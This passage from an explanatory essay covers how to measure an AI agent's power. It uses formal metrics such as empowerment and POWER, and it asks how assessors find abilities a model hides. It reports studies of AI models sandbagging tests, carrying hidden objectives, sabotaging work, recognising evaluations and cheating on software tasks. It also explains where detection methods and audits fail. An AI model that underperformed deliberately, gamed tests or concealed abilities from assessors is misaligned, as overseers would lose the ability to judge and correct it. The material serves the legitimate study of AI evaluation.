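Baldwin also imagines someone who secretly controls the temperature in another person's room and so can get them to take off a sweater. An inventory should therefore include settings that change people's circumstances. If the agent can change the threshold for low-stock warnings, it can make the manager hurry, even though nobody would list that setting as authority over her.

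### A composite index

Some measures combine resources with other signs of power. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes one to track how AI shifts power in society. It would score organizations and groups, not AI models, starting with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. For each pair, the index would record the base, means, scope and amount of one party's power over the other, as in Dahl's scheme, along with the costs to both sides.

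So far the index is a framework without scores. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. They also limit the index to power that one party exercises over another. A finished version might count a company's computing power as part of its base, but it wouldn't measure what the company could do but hasn't done.

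The hospital could still use one entry, what the manager loses by complying. Refusing a bad draft may delay her by two days, but approving it may leave her with worse gloves.

Combining such entries into one score requires weights, and the choice of weights can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent scores 8 for permissions and 2 for budget, and another scores 3 and 6. The first has the higher average if the weights are equal (5 against 4.5), but the second does if budget counts double (5 against 4). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may not be comparable, and plan to also publish a separate profile for each relationship. For a single AI system, the profile is more useful than the combined score.

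### Counting the outcomes an agent could reach

An option-based measure is computed from the outcomes an agent could bring about, whether or not it does. The best known is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It treats the agent's actions as messages and the later state of the world as what a receiver gets. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information the actions could carry about the later state:

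empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, and p(s) is the overall probability of that state. The mutual information, I(A; S), is zero if the agent's choice of action doesn't change the probability of any state. The maximum is over every way the agent might choose its actions, so the result is no lower for an agent that never uses some of them.

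When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. If the purchasing agent can order from any of eight suppliers, it has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of empowerment. If the hospital revokes a permission and leaves the agent only two suppliers, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. The record of the agent's orders may not change if it was already ordering from only those two.

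Other people's responses affect an agent's empowerment. Suppose the agent must place one order with one of the eight suppliers, and the manager cancels two-thirds of its orders at random. An order that goes through carries 3 bits, but only a third go through, so the agent's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1 even though its permissions haven't changed.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined a related measure called POWER, which asks how well the agent could do, on average, across many possible goals:

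POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

A goal is a rule R that gives each state a reward. V*(s) is the total reward a perfect planner could expect from state s onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. E is the average over goals drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

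Suppose each supplier's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and the agent's choice of supplier is permanent. With k suppliers to choose from, POWER is the expected reward of the best one, k/(k + 1). If revoking the permission leaves the agent with two suppliers instead of eight, POWER falls from 0.89 to 0.67. Going from eight to sixteen would add one bit of empowerment but raise POWER only to 0.94, because an added supplier is seldom much better than the best of the original eight.

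### Estimating empowerment from an agent's runs

Nobody can list every state that a language model could reach on the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead estimates a version of empowerment from records of what an agent did. Its program, EELMA, learns to predict later observations from the current one, with and without the agent's action as an input. The more the action improves the prediction, the higher the estimate. EELMA also converts text into a numerical form in which different descriptions of the same state are similar, so that a change of wording doesn't count as a change in the world.

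In small puzzles where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. They then tested agents on realistic websites. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher estimates also did better at their tasks. The shopping sites showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

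Song and colleagues measure "effective empowerment", which depends on how the agent actually chooses its actions. That is the main problem with using it to find latent power. Suppose the purchasing agent could order from eight suppliers but splits its orders evenly between two. Its empowerment in the original sense is 3 bits, but its effective empowerment is 1 bit. When the hospital revokes access to the other six, empowerment falls to 1 bit and effective empowerment stays the same. Effective empowerment therefore misses the unused options, as a behavioral measure would.

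An experiment by Song and colleagues shows both the value of the method and this weakness. They changed a shopping site so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in before doing its administrative tasks. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details had an average estimate of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones, even though nobody had told the program that logging in mattered. A hospital that ran such a monitor might notice when its agent first used the forgotten login, but the monitor would show nothing before then.

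The negative value is an estimation error, since the true quantity can't be below zero. An error of about a tenth of a bit is substantial compared with a reading of a quarter of a bit, so single readings deserve caution.

The estimate can also be too high. On customer service tasks for a retailer, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made many kinds of invalid request, and the program counted the variety of error messages they got back as influence over the environment. On Reddit tasks, Qwen's estimate was high partly because 40 percent of its runs left the test site for outside websites. Song and colleagues treat that as inflating the score, since the model was failing its tasks, but someone assessing power might consider it one of the more important findings.

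An assessor can partly overcome the method's dependence on habit by giving the agent many different goals. Song and colleagues did this to get varied behavior for their estimates. If the hospital asks a test copy to order from each of the eight suppliers in turn, the six neglected ones will appear in the record, but the hospital can't ask for outcomes nobody has thought of.

### Measuring the power people have left

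Another approach is to measure what people can still bring about when an AI system is present. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed such a metric as an objective for AI systems, but an assessor could also compute it for the people around an existing one. A person's power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if that were the goal, and the sum covers every goal the person might have. If the person can choose among k goals and be sure of achieving any one of them, W is log₂ k, the same as empowerment.

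The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham recommend setting it to 2. A manager who can choose between two certain outcomes then has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, she can reach each of four outcomes with probability 1/2. The squared probabilities sum to 4 × 1/4 = 1, so her power is 0 bits. With ζ at 1, both situations would score 1 bit.

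In the hospital example, the metric can detect agenda control. A manager who can order gloves from any of nine suppliers has log₂ 9 (about 3.2) bits. If she can only sign or reject a single draft, and a rejection means no gloves, she has two possible outcomes and 1 bit.

The manager's power depends on her beliefs as well as the rules. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person plans as though the AI system will do the worst thing it hasn't committed to avoid. If the agent would redraft any order on request but nobody has told the manager, she sees no advantage in asking, and the eight other suppliers remain mostly out of reach. A firm promise to redraft would increase her power without changing the software's abilities. The assessor has to supply these beliefs, for example by asking the manager what she expects to happen after a rejection.

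The manager and the agent can both have high scores. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who would each go along with any suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings, given how the others would respond. In the same way, a manager who would sign anything and an agent that would draft anything could each bring about any of the nine orders. Measures of this kind show what each party could do if the other kept behaving as the model assumes, so they can show who would prevail in a conflict only if the model includes one.

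Heitzig and Potham also combine many people's power into a total that penalizes inequality. In one version, each person with W bits contributes −2^(−W), so two people with 2 bits each have a total of −0.5, while one person with 4 bits and another with 0 have a total of about −1.06. The second total is worse, although both pairs have 4 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds its total in similar stages, starting with one person's ability to attain one goal and ending with everybody's power over the long term. It also takes a model of how people behave as given. The individual values are more useful to an assessor than the total, because they show whether the manager, the nurses or the suppliers lost power.

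### What the calculation assumes

Option-based measures detect unused abilities, which most of the measures discussed so far can't do. But they require someone to build a model of the agent's surroundings, and they miss any option the model leaves out. For example, if nobody knows about the login, the calculation will omit it, just as the inventory did.

The model also determines what counts as a different outcome. A choice among eight suppliers is 3 bits, but if the agent can also choose among five delivery days for each, there are 40 outcomes, or 5.3 bits. If the eight suppliers sell identical gloves at the same price, an assessor might reasonably count one outcome, or 0 bits. The right count depends on the purpose of the assessment. Bits also don't measure importance, so a choice among eight glove suppliers scores higher than the choice of whether a ward gets its blood thinners.

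The time horizon can matter as much as the permissions. If the agent has accounts with two suppliers and can open accounts with six more in five days, it has 1 bit of empowerment over one day and 3 bits over a week. A short horizon therefore makes an agent that can acquire resources look much weaker than it is. A very long horizon makes it look stronger than it is, because almost anything might become reachable and the model's predictions of how people will respond become less reliable. Reporting the result for a day, a month and a year would show how quickly the agent's options grow.

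Channel capacity and POWER both assume an agent that can find and carry out whichever actions work best, but real agents often lack the skill to do so. Song and colleagues tested an agent on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, the agent's effective empowerment fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits, although the puzzle and the permitted moves were the same. They also found that agents' effective empowerment fell further short of the theoretical maximum as the puzzles became harder.

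An assessor could use the agent's measured skill instead, but that may be too low if the tests were poor or the agent was hiding its abilities. The measurement may also go out of date if the vendor installs a better model that inherits the old one's permissions. It seems best to calculate both a value that assumes perfect skill, which shows what the permissions allow, and one based on tests, which shows what the present agent has demonstrated. If the first is 5 bits and the second is 1 bit, the claim that the agent has little power depends on the agent remaining as unskilled as it appeared in the tests.

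### Comparing two positions

These assumptions matter more because reasonable measures don't all rank an agent's possible positions in the same order, and Tarsney shows why. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, and he asks which of two positions an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals.

Suppose the hospital has four glove suppliers and picks one partly by chance. In one position, the agent can exclude any one supplier, leaving each of the other three with a 1/3 chance. In the other, it can favor any one supplier, giving that supplier a 1/2 chance and each of the others a 1/6 chance. This is Tarsney's example with the number of outcomes set at four.

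An agent that would accept any supplier but one would rather exclude that supplier than favor another, because excluding it guarantees an acceptable supplier, while favoring another leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that values only one supplier would rather favor it, because that gives a 1/2 chance of getting it instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves from such cases that no ranking of positions can both cover every pair and reliably predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

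Working out the earlier measures for these two positions gives three different answers:

| Measure | Can exclude one supplier | Can favor one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| POWER, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Heitzig and Potham's metric, with ζ = 2 | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |

The last row treats each supplier as a possible goal and applies the metric to the agent instead of a person. Empowerment scores the ability to exclude above the ability to favor, Heitzig and Potham's metric does the reverse, and POWER scores them equally. All three are computed correctly from the same facts. A vendor that wanted its agent to seem weak could choose whichever measure gave the lowest number, so the assessor should choose one before seeing the results and explain why it suits the case.

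Tarsney's result weakens specific claims less. A hospital that wants to know whether the agent can get a certain brand ordered doesn't need to rank positions, because it can compute the chance directly. That chance is 1/2 for an agent that can favor a supplier and 1/3 for one that can only exclude a supplier. Knowing something about the agent's goals would also help, such as whether its instructions tell it to avoid late deliveries above all.

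Some comparisons of power hold whatever the agent's goals are. If an agent keeps every option it had and gains a new one, it has more power in Tarsney's most basic sense, and an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set of options. The ranking is also clear when one position offers near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney notes that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither condition will hold often.

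Revoking a permission is one of the easier cases. When the agent went from eight suppliers to two, it lost options and gained none, so the hospital can say that the agent's power over glove orders fell, provided that nothing else changed. But the manager might start reading the drafts less carefully because she knows that the agent has fewer permissions. The agent could then get orders past her that she would once have stopped, which would make the comparison harder.

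## Testing for abilities the AI system may be hiding

People adjust their behavior to an AI system's power only if they know about it, so an assessor can't find a concealed ability by studying their behavior. If the purchasing agent could forecast glove prices much better than it did in the hospital's tests, and were hiding this, the manager would behave just as she would if it couldn't. An on-call buyer or a month of scored drafts wouldn't reveal the ability, because those tests examine the people around the agent, and the assessor would have to examine the agent itself.

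Research on secret weapons describes the same contrast from the holder's side. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Green and Long argue that rival states in peacetime face a trade-off between revealing a secret military capability for political advantage and hiding it so that it will work in a war. Hiding it makes a countermeasure less likely but leaves the rival "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". In an earlier outline of the project, Long (2016) compared this to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which failed to deter an attack because its builders had kept it secret.

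Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it has a potential duplicate or if the rival may be unable to counter it. The hospital could easily counter most of the purchasing agent's abilities once it knew of them, by revoking a login or giving a task to someone else. If the comparison holds, a strategic vendor or AI system would have most reason to hide the abilities that an assessor could most easily counter.

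Secrecy may also be temporary. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen writes that states might reveal secret capabilities during a crisis to substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A vendor might similarly wait for a contract dispute to reveal that its agent can do far more than the hospital's tests had shown or the agent's behavior over the previous year had suggested.

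### Three causes of a low score

Suppose the hospital asks the agent to forecast the prices of 100 products, and the forecasts are off by 20 percent on average. The hospital can't tell from this score which of three explanations is right. The agent may be unable to do better. The hospital may have left out the price history or otherwise done a poor job of elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show the most it can do. Or the agent may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability.

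Sandbagging is hard to detect because it is underperformance relative to an ability that may be unknown, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out. In that paper's experiment, a prompt told a model that a high score on a fictional test of dangerous abilities would lead to the model being modified, and that it should covertly underperform. A wrong answer counted as sandbagging only if an AI judge read the model's reasoning and concluded that the error was deliberate. This excludes honest mistakes, but it would miss a model that underperforms without writing down its reasons.

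A model may also underperform on tests without deciding to. A developer could train it to fail them, or could try to remove a dangerous ability and only suppress it. In the second case, the ability is latent but nobody is concealing it. An assessor who only wants to know what the model could do needs to find the ability, whatever suppressed it. To decide whether to trust the model in other matters, the assessor also needs to know why it underperformed.

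### A contest to find sandbagging models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested detection methods in a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team had trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless the input contained a password. The password had to raise each model's score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more, which showed that the model still had the ability. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises.

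The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were harmless. The red team gave Baobab and Maple odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to attract suspicion. Oak also had the double negatives, so an odd habit didn't prove that a model was harmless.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal workings. It then had another 80 in which it could also train the models. It gave these probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

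| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on the hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged two and a half correct classifications. After the first phase, the team reported that it was confident only Cedar should be deployed.

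The percentages probably exaggerate the team's confidence, because the rules required at least 90 percent for a sandbagger and at most 50 percent for a harmless model. In an easier trial game with five other models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the harmless models. The results therefore depend heavily on how hard someone has tried to defeat the tests, and ten models are too few to estimate general error rates.

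### Better prompts and direct questions

The simplest way to look for a hidden ability is to repeat the test with better instructions. This detects sandbagging only if a sandbagging model improves more than an honest one. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, which it didn't expect to help an honest model. Honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers or more, and Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew.

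If a better prompt cuts the purchasing agent's forecasting error from 20 to 12 percent, the hospital's original test underestimated what the agent could do. The improvement doesn't show that the agent was hiding its ability, and the agent may be able to do better than 12 percent.

Asking a model whether it sandbags is not a reliable test. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models known to sandbag and to ordinary models. One ordinary Llama model falsely admitted to sandbagging on 3 of the 11 questions and a smaller one on 6, while three other ordinary models made no false admissions. A confession is therefore weak evidence unless the assessor knows how often a harmless version of the same model confesses.

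### Results that don't fit together

An assessor can also compare scores on related tasks. An agent that calculates bulk discounts correctly but can't total an invoice deserves a closer look. This method fails when related abilities don't rise and fall together. In the sandbagging game, a small model that the blue team knew to be harmless scored 97 percent at tic-tac-toe, better than some much larger models. Anyone who expected larger models to win more often would have suspected the larger ones of sandbagging. The red team had also padded a copy of the small model, called Yew, to make it look larger, and the blue team was suspicious of Yew partly because they expected it to perform better.

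Testers can also make the opposite error and miss abilities that a system is hiding. Cedar underperformed so broadly, and so much like a weaker model, that the blue team found no suspicious pattern in its answers.

Psychologists use a stricter version of this test to detect patients who fake a disability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at about chance, while someone who scores well below chance must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. Suppose the purchasing agent has to predict which of two suppliers will be cheaper next month, for 100 pairs of suppliers. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers, and would give 30 or fewer only about once in 25,000 tests. A score of 30 would be strong evidence that the agent has relevant information. The agent might still not be sandbagging, because it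 could be applying a bad rule, such as expecting the cheaper supplier to stay cheaper in a market where low prices soon rise.

A score near chance doesn't rule out sandbagging. In one study, small language models told to underperform tended to favor a certain answer position instead of avoiding the correct answers. If a test presents 100 pairs of suppliers in random order, a model that always picks the first supplier will get about 50 right, about as many as by guessing. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), treats this preference as a possible warning sign, but acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate a normal pattern of answers.

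### Training the model on the task

The blue team's best method was fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model more training. For each test, the team trained the model on a single correct answer from a stronger model. The idea is that one example can unlock an ability the model already has but can't teach the model much. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team went from thinking Cedar was probably harmless to being almost certain that it was sandbagging.

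The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. Later analysis showed that doing so would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. During the game, the team had trained Oak on other tasks and seen no improvement on the hacking exercises, so it wrongly became less suspicious. Training on one task can reveal a model that sandbags broadly but miss one that does so selectively.

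Fine-tuning also caused false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, and the harmless reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain can overstate how much ability it was hiding. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from fine-tuning came from something other than removing the sandbagging.

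Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend this kind of training for now. This suits an assessor measuring power. If the agent's forecasting error falls from 20 to 6 percent after one worked example, the hospital knows the agent can reach 6 percent with very little help. It can base its estimate on that figure without deciding whether the agent had been hiding the ability.

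But someone has to provide a correct example, which is difficult for an open-ended task such as negotiating with a supplier. A model might also perform well during training to avoid further changes and keep underperforming elsewhere. And a hospital that rents its agent from a vendor may not be able to train the model at all.

### Examining internal representations

Assessors with access to a model's internal workings can use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The blue team trained probes to distinguish statements a model made when told to be honest from those it made when told to be dishonest. The method assumes that sandbagging looks similar inside the model to the deception in those examples. It also requires some behavior that the assessor knows to be honest as a baseline.

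The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tests, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to change its verdict. Later analysis found that the probes showed no more deception in Oak when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. Double negatives caused false alarms in both Baobab and Oak. Maple also scored high, but only because the team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations. The high scores disappeared when the comparison used a larger and more varied set.

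After the game, the researchers added random noise to the models, since noise might disrupt the sandbagging more than the underlying skill. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9 percent on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4 percent on tasks where it performed well. The results varied too much for that difference to identify a sandbagger reliably.

### Audits for a hidden objective

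Tests for sandbagging start with a score that may be too low, whereas auditors looking for a hidden objective don't know what that objective is. These audits are relevant here because an AI system's objectives affect whether it would hide its abilities and what it would do with them.

In 2025, researchers including Samuel Marks at Anthropic audited a model that they had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the model was then trained further to hide these biases. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective. This is a much better result than in the sandbagging game, but Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier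 audit had no harmless decoys. It therefore doesn't show how often the same auditors would have wrongly accused a harmless model.

AI auditors did worse on the same model. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI auditor found the hidden goal 13 percent of the time. Combining the findings of many auditors raised this to 42 percent. To succeed, the auditors needed interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and a tool for searching the training data. A hospital would probably have neither. Anthropic used this model while developing the auditor, so success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

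*Diff Mining* presents a newer method that compares a model's outputs before and after additional training. The method identified words connected with individual biases, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", and the biases' common theme, AI reward models. To use it, the hospital would need an earlier version of the model from the vendor.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58 percent, but the gain depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool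 improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some tools lowered the investigator's success rate. One that altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest brought the rate down to 22.3 percent, partly because models then admitted to faults they didn't have. Allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones also makes the results look better than they would in a real audit. All 56 models had something to find, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

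Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless models. A human auditor with an automated assistant classified all five correctly in two hours. The assistant alone found only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost that evidence when it summarized about 2,100 transcripts.

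None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide what they were doing, so catching them was easier than finding a concealed ability. The sample was also very small. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, clearing both harmless models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent, and catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 percent.

### Models that recognize a test

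All these methods become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish test transcripts from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest.

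These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked, not how often they think of this unprompted. Some models do mention being tested in their reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of doing so rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. The rate of such remarks is a lower bound on how often a model recognizes a test, because it can recognize one without mentioning it.

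*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable. The decision seems reasonable, since good behavior in such a test might not carry over to ordinary use. But it left open whether the model would have behaved differently in ordinary use.

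The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which awareness of being tested caused models to take fewer covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a different study, in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect probably differs between models and tasks, so an assessor should measure it directly.

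The hospital could ask the agent for 200 similar price forecasts, giving it the same information for each but labeling half as a test and mixing the other half into its ordinary work. If the average error is 20 percent on the labeled forecasts and 8 percent on the others, the agent does worse when it is told that it is being tested. Equal errors would be less informative, because the agent might have recognized both halves as a test, or neither.

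A model that correctly identifies a test may still be trying as hard as it would in real use, just as a student may do her best on an exam. Awareness of the test removes one obstacle to sandbagging, but to show that the model is hiding an ability, the assessor still needs evidence that it can do better than it did.

### When a model cheats on the test

Cheating creates a different problem, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

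| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

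Cheating differs from sandbagging because it raises a score instead of lowering it. It doesn't prove that the model has a hidden ability to do the task, since a model that finds the answer in a hidden file may not have been able to work it out. But the attempt does show skill at finding flaws in a computer system, which matters to anyone assessing power. The hospital should want to know whether its agent can get around the ordering system's checks, even if the agent can't forecast prices.

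Other test results led METR to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models at software and research. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's fairly obvious misbehavior, because this suggests the company would notice worse tendencies. That inference is weaker for a model that conceals its behavior well. METR warns that if future models show far fewer faults, they may have learned to avoid detection.

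### How much a clean result changes the probability

A clean result lowers the probability of concealment by an amount that depends mainly on how often the test catches agents that are concealing something. Suppose the assessor starts with a 10 percent probability that the purchasing agent is hiding an important ability, and 5 percent of honest agents set off a false alarm. Among 1,000 such agents, 100 are concealing something and 900 are not, and 855 of the honest ones pass:

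| Share of concealers the test catches | Concealers that pass | Honest agents that pass | Probability of concealment after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |

Passing the first test lowers the probability that an agent is hiding abilities from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. Passing the second leaves it almost unchanged, although either result could truthfully be reported as "no evidence of hidden abilities". An alarm raises the probability to 57 percent with the first test but only to 18 percent with the second, so most of the agents the second test flags are honest.

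Repeating the test helps only if the second attempt could catch what the first one missed. Clean results on two independent tests that each catch 60 percent of concealers would lower the probability of concealment to about 1.9 percent. If every concealer that passes the first test undetected also passes the second, the probability stays near 4.5 percent. The result also depends on the starting probability: after one clean result on the 60 percent test, an assessor who started at 1 percent would end at 0.4 percent, and one who started at 50 percent would end at 30 percent.

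The hardest number to establish is how often the test catches a model that is hiding an ability. To estimate it, the hospital's assessor could ask the vendor to train 20 copies of the agent to hide their forecasting ability, mix them with 20 ordinary copies, and have someone who doesn't know which is which run the test. *SysAdmin*'s positive control can't supply this number, because its model was openly instructed to seek power and had nothing to hide.

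If the test catches 12 of the 20, its estimated detection rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of concealment after a clean result is then between 2 and 7 percent. Even this range assumes that a real concealer would be about as easy to catch as the trained copies. Taylor and colleagues warn that it might be harder to catch, because a model that underperforms for reasons of its own could adapt to the assessor's efforts in ways that a password-locked model doesn't.

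## What happens when a measure of power becomes a target

A vendor that knows how the hospital will test the purchasing agent can keep adjusting the agent until it passes. These adjustments may reduce the agent's power or only improve its score. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, report his original claim that a statistical pattern will usually break down once somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong, because a measure under pressure can keep some of its value. How much it keeps depends on who applies the pressure and how.

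Choosing among models usually puts the least pressure on the measure. If the hospital tests ten agents and buys the one with the lowest power score, it hasn't changed any of them. Training puts more pressure on the measure, because rewarding a model for low scores changes the model in whatever way lowers them, including ways nobody intended. A system can also try to lower its own score, as a sandbagging model does on a test of ability, and it may find weaknesses in the measure that selection and training would have missed.

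### Four ways a power measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy measure when somebody optimizes the measure. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a vendor tests 100 versions of the purchasing agent and counts each version's attempts to get access that its tasks didn't require. The average is 10 attempts, and the best version makes 2. If scores and errors are roughly normally distributed, then

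expected true value = average + (score − average) × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If half the variance is noise, the best version will average about 6 attempts in a new test. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat, since an assessor who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it. The hospital could also retest the winning version on new tasks.

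The correction can fail if a few errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the problem stays mild. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the best scores. Logging faults might produce such errors. If most versions' logs miss one or two attempts but a few miss hundreds, some of the logs with the fewest recorded attempts could belong to the versions that made the most.

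In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a measure outside the range where it was reliable. Suppose the hospital has found that the manager catches more planted errors the longer she reads a draft, at least between one and five minutes. It uses her reading time to measure how hard it would be for an agent to get a bad order past her, and picks the agent whose drafts she reads longest. She spends twenty minutes on each of that agent's drafts because they are forty pages long and she can't find the price. The hospital could detect this failure of the measure by planting errors in the longer drafts too.

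Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. An agent with fewer permissions usually has less power, so the hospital tells its technicians to cut the agent's permissions from forty to ten. They do this by replacing thirty-one narrow permissions with one broad administrator permission, which lets the agent do more than before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning and makes the grades useless for measuring it.

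In adversarial Goodhart, a measure fails because of the actions of someone whose goals differ from those of the person using it. In the classic example, British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A hospital could create a similar incentive by paying its vendor a bonus whenever the manager overrules at least 5 percent of the agent's drafts, on the theory that an agent has less power if people overrule it. The vendor could earn the bonus by adding a few absurd drafts each week for her to reject. An AI system with its own reasons to keep its power might do the same without the vendor's help.

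### A thousand variants

The effect of training on a power measure is easiest to see with invented numbers. A developer has 1,000 variants of a model. Of these, 900 have no tendency to gain power, 80 show one openly and 20 conceal one. The measure detects only the open cases. Training against it cures 60 of the 80 and teaches the other 20 to conceal the tendency:

| | Before training | After training |
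|---|---|---|
| No tendency to gain power | 900 | 960 |
| Open tendency | 80 | 0 |
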